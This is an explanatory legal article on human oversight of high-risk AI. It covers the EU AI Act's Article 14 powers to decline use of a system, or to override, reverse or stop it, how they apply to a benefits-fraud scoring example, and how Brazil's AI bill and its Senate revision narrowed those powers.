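# Human oversight of high-risk AI in law: the power to decline use or override outputs, and its limits

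## High-risk AI and the people who supervise it

Human oversight, in AI law, is the requirement that a person be able to watch an AI system and step in when something looks wrong. Stepping in can mean handling a case without the system, replacing its result, or switching it off. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed version of the requirement, and a Brazilian bill of 2023 proposed nearly the same wording. Legislators require oversight only for systems they class as high-risk because of their uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan or a benefit.

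### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems, the next level, are lawful, but the organisations that make and use them must meet conditions, including human oversight. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the two ways a system can become high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the fullest official reading so far.

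One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A safety component is a part that prevents or reduces danger, or would create danger if it failed. Since July 2026, software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

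The other route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas qualifies only if its specific use is on the list. In employment, for example, the list covers software that ranks job candidates but not software that matches employees to free desks.

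Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This can include some general-purpose systems. If a company markets a chatbot as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising suggests otherwise.

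Providers may exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, compares completed decisions with earlier patterns, or does preparatory work before an assessment. They may never exempt a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, health, economic situation or similar traits.

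### The benefits office

Suppose a public office that pays sickness benefit buys software that reads each application and flags those that look fraudulent. A case handler investigates the flagged claims and decides whether they are fraudulent. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes a nearly identical example and classes the software as high-risk. The flag still determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal, and for someone living on sickness benefit, delay alone can do real damage.

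According to the European Commission, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement, so the case handler's presence does not lower the classification. This reasoning is sound, because otherwise a provider could avoid the legal duty of human oversight just by promising human involvement. The exemption for minor tasks would not apply either if the software uses personal data to judge how likely a claimant is to cheat, since that is profiling. The exemption can cover a tool that only summarises medical reports for the same case handler, who must still review the relevant information in them. The Annex III entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, such as those used by banks, but the entry on public benefits has no such exception.

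The software company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The office is the deployer because it uses the system under its authority. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an authority that builds its own system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. The case handler is the supervisor, a short name for the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The claimant is the affected person, a term the Act uses but does not define.

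The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company and the office. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, and to supply it so that the case handler can understand its limits and decline to use it, override its output or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, to support them, and to tell claimants that they are subject to the system. Neither article gives the claimant any control over the system.

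People can supervise an AI system at different points in the process. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. For example, a claim flagged for suspected fraud waits in a case handler's queue. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when software suspends payments on its own and an official monitors the totals. Human review comes later, when a person reconsiders a decision, usually because the affected person has asked. One office can use different arrangements for different claims. If only flagged claims reach a case handler and the rest go straight to payment, a person is in the loop for suspected fraud, but nobody checks the claims the software let through.

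Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit a high-risk system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not generally require a human in the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift that rule for police, border and asylum work.

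All these arrangements are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A case handler who opens a file with a fraud warning may read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as concealment. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of it. This is a modest requirement, because people can know about a bias and still be influenced by it.

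### How human intervention entered the law

The idea is much older than the AI Act. In January 1978, after an outcry over a government plan to link its files on citizens, France passed a law on computing and civil liberties. When a ruling assessed someone's behaviour, judges could not base it even partly on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies could use a profile in such decisions, but not as the only basis.

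The EU adopted the milder rule, the one for officials and companies. Its 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for instance, their creditworthiness or performance at work. When the Commission explained a draft in 1992, it warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The right nevertheless depended on whether a decision was solely automated, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept that test in Article 22.

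In 2019, a group of experts appointed by the Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. Besides humans in and on the loop, they describe a "human in command", who oversees the whole activity of a system, can decide when to use it, including not using it in a particular situation, and can override its decisions.

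Two years later, in April 2021, the Commission proposed making this a legal duty. Article 14 of its proposed AI Act already included the power not to use a high-risk system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, in close to the final wording. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament then changed many other parts of the proposal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) singles out a new chapter on general-purpose models. The main addition on oversight concerned staffing. The 2021 draft largely left deployers to organise their own staff, but the final Act, published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, requires them to choose supervisors who have competence, training and authority.

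The two lines of law have never merged, so the benefits office has to satisfy both. Data protection law gives a person a claim based on a decision about them, while the AI Act puts duties on the organisations behind a system before any decision has been made.

### What applies in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its parts take effect in stages, and the duties for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, on 27 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. This amending law, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also pushed back the duties for Annex I products, by a year. The timetable is now:

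| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on prohibited practices; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency about chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans covering sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, Articles 14 and 26 included |
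| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Late technical standards were a large part of the reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published only one such standard for the Act, on quality management. Companies still have no harmonised standard that describes an adequate override control. They would be unwise to count on another delay, though. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on when standards arrive.

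For now, the AI Act does not require the benefits office to assign a supervisor to its fraud flags, but the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions still apply to the office.

The European Union postponed the human oversight requirements in Articles 14 and 26 without changing the wording of either article, and told the Commission to cover Article 26 in its guidelines on how to apply the Act. It did change Article 4, on AI literacy, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls this a softening that lowers the risk to a business whose employees fall short. Once Article 26 applies, the change should matter little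 for supervisors, because that article separately requires them to be competent and trained. Until then, the weaker Article 4 is the only training duty in the Act that covers them.

A new paragraph in Article 2 lets the Commission limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, for Annex I systems where product law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This power does not cover Annex III systems, such as the one in the benefits office, or the deployer's duty in Article 26.

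#### Systems already on the market

The amended Act exempts high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before the duties for their category start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so a company using an older hiring tool need not assign someone to supervise it under Article 26.

The European Union also explains in the recitals that the test applies to a type and model, not to each copy. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without building in the oversight measures, as long as it doesn't change the design. This gives providers a reason to rush out a first unit and put off redesigns. It will be hard to say how much change is too much for software that its makers update constantly. A recital of the 2024 Act equates a significant change with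 a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines partly by what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, but an older Annex III system will often not have had one.

Public authorities have less leeway, because providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The benefits office could therefore leave an old, unchanged system unsupervised until then.

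#### Machinery

Until July 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply directly to machinery, one of the products listed in Annex I. The amending regulation moved machinery to Section B of that annex, where sector-specific law applies instead of most of the Act. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

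Manufacturers of AI-driven machines will thus still have to make human oversight possible, but under a different law. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so a factory that uses such a machine will not, by this route, come under the Act's duty to assign its oversight to a competent, trained person with authority.

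## What it means to decline, disregard, override, reverse or stop

Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act requires that a supervisor be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use a high-risk system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), the supervisor must also be able to interrupt the running system with a stop button or something similar. The Act defines none of these verbs, and people often use "override" for all of them. The differences matter because an office can make one of these powers easy to use and another impossible.

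### Five powers in one office

Suppose the benefits office's fraud software gives each claim a risk score and recommends "pay" or "suspend". A case handler then decides.

The handler declines to use the system by deciding a claim without it. For example, a handler who knows that the software reads files with foreign medical certificates badly might work from the file and the office's ordinary rules instead. This is hard to arrange if the software scores every claim on arrival. If the score has already sent the claim to the back of the queue, the office has used the system, whatever the handler does next.

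To disregard an output is to see it and give it no weight. The handler reads "suspend", then examines the claim as if there were no score. The result may still be a suspension if the evidence of fraud is good. That result looks the same as if the handler had followed the output, so the override rate (the share of outputs that supervisors change) misses every case in which a supervisor disregarded the output and reached the same answer.

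Overriding an output means replacing it with a different result. For example, the software recommends "suspend" and the handler enters "pay". The override takes effect only if the payment system follows the handler's entry. If the system still acts on the original recommendation, the claimant goes unpaid even though the records show a successful override.

Reversing means undoing a result that has already taken effect. For example, the handler suspends a claim on Monday after reading the system's recommendation, then restores the payments on Thursday when a doctor's letter arrives. Article 14 refers to reversing the system's output. If the software suspends payments by itself, the suspension is the output, but here the handler suspended them. Undoing that suspension also means changing an official decision, and administrative law may set conditions for doing so.

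Stopping halts the system for every claim. A handler might do this after noticing that the software has scored a whole day's claims against the wrong records. Point (e) requires the system to halt "in a safe state", which is less obvious for a benefits office than for a robot arm that must not drop its load. If switching off the scoring also freezes every open claim, sick people go without money. If the office pays all claims until the software returns, it will pay some fraudulent ones. Paying looks like the safer state, since Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and does not mention budgets. Point (e) also covers milder interventions, such as switching off the recommendations while leaving the scores on.

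Article 14 does not spell out what each power needs in practice, but much of it follows from the verbs:

| Power | Interface | Log | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline use | A way to take a claim out of the system before its score affects anything | That a handler decided without the system, and why | A manual procedure, and staff who know it |
| Disregard | A way to decide without first accepting or rejecting the score | That the handler gave the score no weight, even if the result matches | Enough evidence in the file to decide on |
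| Override | A field for a different result, which later systems follow | Both results, the handler's name and the reason | A clear rule on which result counts |
| Reverse | Access to past results and a command that undoes them | When the result took effect, when it ended and who received it | Back payments and corrections to anyone who relied on it |
| Stop | A control that halts all scoring and confirms the halt | The time, the person and the claims caught midway | A default for open claims, and manual work at full volume |

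A log that records only the click is of limited use. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a doctor who overrides a confident recommendation. Six months later the hospital can prove the override, but it may not be able to prove what the doctor saw, which version of the model was running, or whether intervention was still possible. Royce Priem, replying to the post, argued that some of these facts exist only at that moment and are lost unless the system records them then. These are the opinions of forum contributors, and Phiri is promoting their own record-keeping framework. Still, the argument is convincing for reversal in particular, because nobody can tell from an entry reading "reversed" whether a suspension lasted a minute or until the rent was overdue.

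### Suspension, review and refusal

The deployer's duty to suspend a system is separate from the supervisor's ability to press the stop button. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists suspension among the deployer's tasks, separately from the supervisor's ability to press stop.

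A supervisor can use the stop button without meeting any legal threshold. A handler may stop the software at ten because a data feed is late and restart it at noon, without having to report it. The duty to suspend falls on the office as an organisation, and it applies even if no handler has stopped the software. But supervisors' behaviour can help trigger that duty. If handlers repeatedly decline to use the software for one group of claimants over several weeks, the office will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to suspect a risk.

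Suspension needs a record of its own. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, ask the makers of hiring software how the system logs a deployer's decision to suspend, how much time passed between the first sign of risk and the suspension, and what proves that the authority received the notice. Without the timings, nobody could check whether the deployer acted "without undue delay".

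In a human review, an official may reverse the output with the same command a supervisor would use, possibly on evidence the software never had. But the office must respond to a claimant's request for review, whereas a supervisor reverses an output on their own initiative. Review also differs from the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act. That article requires a deployer to explain the system's role in certain decisions, but a claimant can receive a clear explanation and still be refused payment.

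A claimant may also ask in advance that no AI assess the claim. The handler can agree and decline to use the system, or can refuse the request, and Article 14 provides no appeal. The GDPR's separate right concerning solely automated decisions is not a general right to avoid software that advises a human decision-maker.

### Who builds the power

Article 14(3) provides for two kinds of oversight measure, and a provider can use one or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system before sale, when technically feasible, and identifies the second kind for the deployer to carry out. In the benefits office, the software company would build the override field, the stop control and perhaps a delay before any suspension takes effect. The office would supply the manual procedure, the staff to run it and a rule on who may press stop.

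In both cases the provider must identify the measures, although the office knows its own staff and claimants far better. VDE explains that providers must put the oversight information in the instructions for use, and deployers must take steps to ensure that they use the system as instructed. If the company's instructions say that every handler must be able to decide a claim on paper, the office must make that possible, but Article 14 does not require it to do so if the instructions leave this out.

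Article 14(4) limits how far a provider could rely on the words "one or both" to leave oversight measures to its customers. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables supervisors to use their powers, "as appropriate and proportionate". If the software lacks an override field, no staffing plan can make up for it. It is debatable whether the provider must build in measures that could also be left to the deployer, such as a second check before a suspension. The provider could make the software require the check, or only recommend it in the manual, where a busy office may ignore it.

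Most of this was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and point (d) barely changed afterwards. Legislators added the requirements that the stop button halt the system in a safe state and that oversight measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context. They also lowered the standard of knowledge for supervisors, who must now "properly" rather than "fully" understand the system's capacities and limitations. That was realistic, because not even the people who train a large neural network fully understand it.

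### The draft standard

A European standard is supposed to turn these duties into engineering requirements. The powers in Article 14 now fall under its Part 3, prEN 18229-3. Many accounts call the standard prEN 18229-1, which was right in February 2026, when ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since divided that draft, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet published in Luxembourg in July, lists Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight.

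The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the Part 3 draft, closely follows the Act's verbs. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and another on bringing the system to a safe state, but no separate clause on declining use. This may be because a provider has less to build for a supervisor who doesn't use the system. That would be unfortunate, since declining depends on details such as whether a score has already affected the queue.

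Other clauses on how the provider chooses its measures cover the time available to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and supervisors who face overload or conflict. The draft sorts measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also sets conditions for measures left to the deployer, including limits on residual risk, the risk that remains after other precautions. If the final text keeps those limits, they could stop a provider from leaving its hardest problems to the deployer.

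Part 1 of CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* requires systems to record events automatically throughout their life. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. That would help an investigator find a faulty model version, but it is narrower than reconstructing what a supervisor saw and did.

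Neither part is final. DIN took public comments on Part 3 until 7 October 2026, and Part 1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standards bodies intend to publish six of their most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote. A positive vote is not guaranteed. According to ETUC, the draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support when its enquiry closed in January 2026, although the final standard was published later that year.

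Even a finished standard creates the legal presumption of compliance only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal. It would also help the software company more than the benefits office. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the same draft, describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

### A test from recruitment

Until the standard arrives, the questions by Punzi and colleagues are among the most concrete tests available. The researchers worked with compliance staff and developers at an Italian bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, to turn the Act's design requirements into 94 checklist items with 488 questions. Their example is a hiring system built on another company's language model. It extracts information from CVs, scores each candidate against the job description and produces a shortlist for a recruiter to choose from.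 The toolkit shows what a careful provider might ask, but it does not show whether the answers lead to better oversight, because the researchers have yet to evaluate it empirically.

Nine of the questions concern Article 14(4)(d). They cover when it would be right not to use the system, when to disregard, override or reverse its output, how the system alerts supervisors to such situations, whether its design lets them respond in time, and how it logs what they do. One of the best is whether supervisors can change outputs outside a set of predefined exceptions, for instance by correcting a misread CV or adjusting a ranking. A provider might well unlock the override field only when the model's confidence is low. That would be hard to reconcile with the words "in any particular situation", and it would prevent supervisors from correcting the output in the worst case, when the model is confident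 and wrong.

Two of the nine questions concern whether the system withholds an output when it is uncertain and whether it suspends itself past some threshold. These are sensible safeguards, but they give the supervisor no power. The benefits software may register no uncertainty about a claim that the handler wants to decide by hand. The questions also treat disregarding, overriding and reversing together, so a product with a good override field and no means of undoing past results could do quite well on most of them. On stopping, the researchers ask what happens to cases that the system processed before a malfunction led to the halt. This question is easy to forget, but stopping the system does not help the people it has already scored.

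Supervisors also need to understand the outputs they override, and Article 14(4)(c) requires that they be able to interpret them correctly. This is difficult in the recruitment example. The researchers warn that a language model's explanation of its own score may be unreliable. If the model is closed, the provider of the hiring tool may lack the technical information to offer a better explanation. The toolkit also includes the question of how recruiters learn that two scores are too close to separate statistically. A recruiter who sees 81 above 80 may hesitate to swap two candidates whose scores are not meaningfully different.

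### Hard cases

The definitions are harder to apply when the supervisor never sees the relevant case. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 400 applicants and displays the top 20. The recruiter can reject or reorder those 20, and the provider can truthfully advertise an override function. But if the software misread someone's degree and ranked them 312th, nobody will open that file. The system's output is the whole ranking, including the 380 people at the bottom, so the recruiter can override only a fraction of it. Access to the full list would satisfy the definition, but few recruiters will read 380 rejected CVs. A random sample of them, plus a warning about candidates just below the cut, would give the recruiter a realistic chance of finding mistakes. The benefits office can similarly miss errors in claims that its software doesn't flag, though these usually cost the office money, whereas in hiring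 an applicant loses the job.

Reversing an output does not help when its effects cannot be undone. The office can restore a suspended benefit with back pay, but a claimant who has lost their flat in the meantime does not get it back. Likewise, money paid to a fraudster may be gone by the time anyone corrects the mistake. For acts like these, the supervisor needs to be able to intervene before the output takes effect. The simplest design is a human in the loop, where no benefit is suspended until a handler confirms the suspension. A waiting period is weaker, because it works only if someone looks at the claim before the period ends. If a provider offers only a reverse button for an irreversible act, the supervisor can correct the records but cannot undo the harm.

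Declining to use a system works only if the office has another way to decide. Offices often buy software to save staff, and after a few years the people who knew how to assess a claim by hand may have left. A handler can then decline to use the system only by leaving the claim undecided, which for the claimant is much the same as a suspension. The software company cannot solve this because it does not employ the staff, but it can state in the instructions that the office must keep a manual procedure. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the measures left to a deployer are feasible, and a provider could put that question to the office before the sale. Article 14 does not specify how many trained people an office must keep. This is probably the weakest point in the design, since the power to stop the system depends on the same people.

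A system can also act faster than anyone can respond. Software that blocks suspicious payments within milliseconds gives the supervisor no time to disregard or override a particular output. The supervisor can still reverse a block afterwards, stop the system, or exclude certain accounts beforehand. A recital to the Act states that, where appropriate, the system should also have built-in constraints that it cannot override itself. In a payment system, that could be a cap on how many accounts it may block in an hour before it has to wait for a person. AI agents raise the same difficulty because they carry out long chains of actions without approval for each step. Much of the human control over such systems lies in limits set earlier, and the supervisor on duty may have had no part in setting them.

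## How Brazil's bill and other national laws word the power

Brazil's 2023 bill reproduced the EU's list of supervisors' powers almost item by item. The Senate then passed a version that shortens the list to four verbs and leaves the details to regulators. The lower house has not yet voted on it. Other jurisdictions take quite different approaches. South Korea requires human supervision of AI without listing the supervisors' powers, Canada's federal government reserves its most serious decisions for officials, and Colorado's 2024 law relied on appeals.

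### The bill as introduced

In *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, Rodrigo Pacheco (2023), then president of the Senate, proposed a general AI law for Brazil that a commission of jurists had drafted. Its categories resemble the EU's. A "fornecedor" is a provider, an "operador" is a deployer, and the high-risk uses in Article 17 include hiring, credit scoring and decisions to grant, reduce or withdraw essential public services. The benefits office's fraud software would almost certainly count as high-risk.

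The power to intervene appears in the five-item closing paragraph of Article 20 of Brazil's bill. Item IV would let supervisors decide, "em qualquer situação específica" (in any specific situation), not to use the system, or to ignore, annul or revert its result. Item V would also let them intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it. Under the first three items, supervisors should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much, and interpret its results correctly.

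All five items follow points (a) to (e) of Article 14(4) in the Commission's 2021 proposal, in the same order. However, Pacheco did not adopt the proposal's requirement that supervisors "fully" understand the system, and Brazil's item V does not mention a stop button. Omitting the stop button probably matters little, since nobody can interrupt software without some kind of control.

The Portuguese verb "anular" could cause more trouble. It means to annul or cancel, and cancelling a recommendation to suspend a benefit is not quite the same as replacing it with a decision to pay. Brazilian administrative law also uses the word for striking down an unlawful act, and distinguishes this from revoking a lawful act that no longer serves the public interest. A cautious official might therefore read item IV too narrowly, as letting them annul an output only if it breaks a rule. Item IV sets no such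 condition, and a risk score is not an administrative act, but a regulation could usefully rule out that reading.

The bill is also vaguer than the EU proposal about who must make oversight possible. The proposal required providers to build systems that people could oversee. Article 20 of the bill addresses everyone who supplies or operates a high-risk system, and its paragraph on supervision does not divide the task between them. If the benefits software had no override field, the software company and the office could each blame the other.

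#### Review and final human determination

An earlier chapter of the bill gave affected persons their own rights. Article 9 let them contest a decision, recommendation or prediction that significantly affected their interests, for instance because it relied on statistically unreliable methods or took too little account of them as individuals. Article 10 let them request human intervention or review. Both articles covered recommendations, so affected persons could use them even if a human had made the final decision on the software's advice.

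Article 11 required significant human involvement in the process and a final determination by a person where an output could have an effect that was irreversible or hard to reverse, or where a decision could endanger someone's life or physical safety. It applied whether or not anyone made a request, was not limited to the listed high-risk uses, and had no exceptions. A claimant could lose a flat after a suspension, which would be hard to reverse, so there is a good argument that Article 11 would have prohibited the office from letting software suspend sickness benefit by itself.

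Similarly, Article 15 would have allowed the police to use remote biometric identification only if a separate federal law authorised it and required a responsible official to review each match before anyone acted against the person identified.

Article 10 made an exception where human review was demonstrably impossible, but the deployer then had to reanalyse the contested decision by some other effective means, consider the person's arguments and repair any damage. The exception did not extend to the supervisors' powers in Article 20.

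### The veto of 2019

Brazil's general data protection law of August 2018 originally gave people a right to have a natural person review decisions based solely on automated processing. That December, before the law took effect, President Michel Temer issued a provisional measure that deleted the words "by a natural person".

In 2019, Congress tried to restore a softer version, in which a person would carry out the review under rules set by the data protection authority. Those rules would take account of the organisation's nature and size and the volume of its data processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July, and Congress let the veto stand.

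Bolsonaro argued on economic grounds that subjecting every automated decision to human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups. He also said it would hamper credit-risk analysis, affecting the supply of credit and even inflation. Cost is a serious objection for a lender that handles thousands of applications a day. But an objection to reviewing every decision fit the vetoed paragraph poorly, because the paragraph would have required review only when someone asked for it, and the authority could have made allowances for small firms.

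Brazilians can still request a review of an automated decision under Article 20 of the data protection law, but the company may have another program do it. Article 10 of Pacheco's bill would have restored human review except where it was impossible. The exception was a concession to those who had objected to the cost.

### What the Senate passed

The Senado Federal's official record of the bill's passage, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists more than 240 amendments. On 10 December 2024 the full Senate adopted a replacement text by the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, with four senators recorded as opposed.

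Article 8 of the text before the National Congress now covers human supervision, which should enable supervisors to understand, interpret, decide and intervene in AI systems, "under the terms of the regulation", and to give priority to managing irreversible risks and impacts. The committee version of November 2024, which Gomes presented with his reasons in *Complementação de Voto*, uses the same four verbs in Portuguese ("compreender, interpretar, decidir e intervir").

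| Subject | EU proposal, 2021 | Brazil's bill, 2023 | Senate text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Fully understand its capacities and limits; monitor it | Understand its capacities and limits; control its operation | Understand |
| Over-reliance | Remain aware of it | Be aware of it | No mention |
| Output | Interpret correctly | Interpret correctly | Interpret |
| Individual cases | Not use the system; disregard, override or reverse its output | Not use the system; ignore, annul or revert its result | Decide |
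| Operation | Intervene, or interrupt with a stop button or similar | Intervene or interrupt | Intervene |
| Exception to supervision | None, but measures fit the circumstances | None | Impossibility or disproportionate effort |

The four verbs are the opening words of items I, III, IV and V in Pacheco's bill. The rest of each item is gone, and so is all of item II, on over-reliance.

Pacheco's item IV let supervisors decide whether to use the system and whether to follow its result. The cut leaves "decide" without an object in Article 8, so what supervisors can decide depends on a regulation nobody has written. The regulator could restore every power in the original list. It could also treat a handler as "deciding" when they confirm a recommendation on a screen that offers no alternative, and a court would have little basis in Article 8's wording to correct that.

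#### The impossibility exception

Article 8 also lifts the duty of supervision if supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the organisation must then adopt effective alternative measures. The Senate widened an exception that Pacheco had written for reviews after a decision, and applied it to supervision.

Impossibility should be rare, since a person can stop even a system that acts too fast for anyone to check each output. Disproportionate effort is much easier to argue. An office that bought fraud software because it had too few handlers could say that examining every flagged claim would defeat the software's purpose. In the Portuguese, "comprovadamente" (demonstrably) modifies only "impossible", so it is unclear whether the office would have to prove disproportionate effort or could merely assert it.

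Article 8 is also vaguer about the alternatives. It requires only that they be effective, whereas Pacheco's Article 10 required repair of the damage and a fresh analysis that considered the person's arguments. Under Article 8's wording, a provider might offer a second algorithm that checks the first. That could catch some mistakes, but it would not enable a person to catch any.

The EU's AI Act has no exception this broad. It allows oversight to vary with the circumstances, but it does not let an organisation drop human oversight of a high-risk system because it takes too much effort.

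#### Review, and the old Article 11

Article 6 of the Senate text gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation, a right to contest decisions, recommendations and predictions, and a right to human review of decisions. That review takes account of the context, the risk and the state of the art. Read literally, the article guarantees a human reviewer for decisions but not for recommendations, which would be odd for the benefits office, where the software only recommends. The rights also cover fewer systems than before, since Pacheco's Articles 9 and 10 applied to any AI system with a significant effect on someone.

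Nothing in the chapter on rights replaces Pacheco's Article 11. Traces of it remain in Article 3, which now lists human "determination" among the law's principles, and in the instruction to prioritise irreversible risks. Neither provision requires a person to make the final decision before the office cuts off a claimant's money.

### The reasons for the changes

Gomes explained some of this in his opinion, which lists the removal of the general "right to human determination" among 17 main changes. He argued that human determination would now apply only to high-risk systems, and that the rights to explanation, review and contestation absorb it and make it more precise. This is only partly convincing, because those rights help someone who already has an outcome to question, whereas Article 11 put a person into the process before the outcome.

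Another change on the list makes the rights depend on what is technically feasible given the state of the art, with effective alternatives where a right is not feasible. Gomes presented this as a way to keep rights and risks consistent.

The list does not include the shortening of the supervisors' powers. The most likely explanation is Gomes's approach to the bill as a whole. He rejected an amendment on the public sector's use of AI, objecting that very prescriptive provisions would make the law obsolete sooner. He also contrasted the new text with the EU's precautionary approach. Citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, he said the EU's approach had been criticized for its disproportionate and static burdens.

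The Senate could have kept the powers in the law and left details such as screens, logs and waiting periods to regulators. Those details suit regulation because a radiologist and a benefits handler need different controls, and a regulator can revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a law. But the original item IV named no technology, and a power to ignore a system's result seems unlikely to become obsolete.

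Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed taking AI used in the administration of justice off the high-risk list if people supervised it. Gomes refused, arguing that supervision does not necessarily lower a system's risk, because operators may trust its results too much and fail to question them. The European Commission reasons similarly about its own high-risk category. It is therefore strange that the Senate's Article 8 no longer mentions over-reliance, which was Gomes's reason for refusing.

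The same senator's Amendment 145 would also have guaranteed human review of algorithmic decisions that affect workers' rights. Gomes accepted it only in part, together with several other labour amendments, and the addition he described was the promotion of training programmes. Training would not give a driver suspended by an app access to a person who can lift the suspension.

Pacheco's bill required providers to assess every system's level of risk before putting it on the market or into service. The Senate also made this assessment a voluntary good practice. Article 8's duties still apply to high-risk systems, but an organisation that skips the assessment may not realise that it needs supervisors.

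### Waiting in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. A special committee has been examining it there with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. He originally expected to deliver his text by the end of that year.

In late May 2026, Ribeiro announced that he plans to take the risk categories out of the bill and let regulators decide what is high-risk, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. His reason is that a technology that looks dangerous today may be well controlled tomorrow. If he keeps Article 8 as it stands, regulators would determine both which systems need supervision and what supervisors can do, and the law itself would guarantee very little.

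The Chamber's Speaker, Hugo Motta, had expected the committee to receive the text on 9 June, but that day he put off the vote. TNOnline's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* reported that the text was unfinished and that the deputies still had to talk to the Senate, which must consider any changes they make. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill by 1 October.

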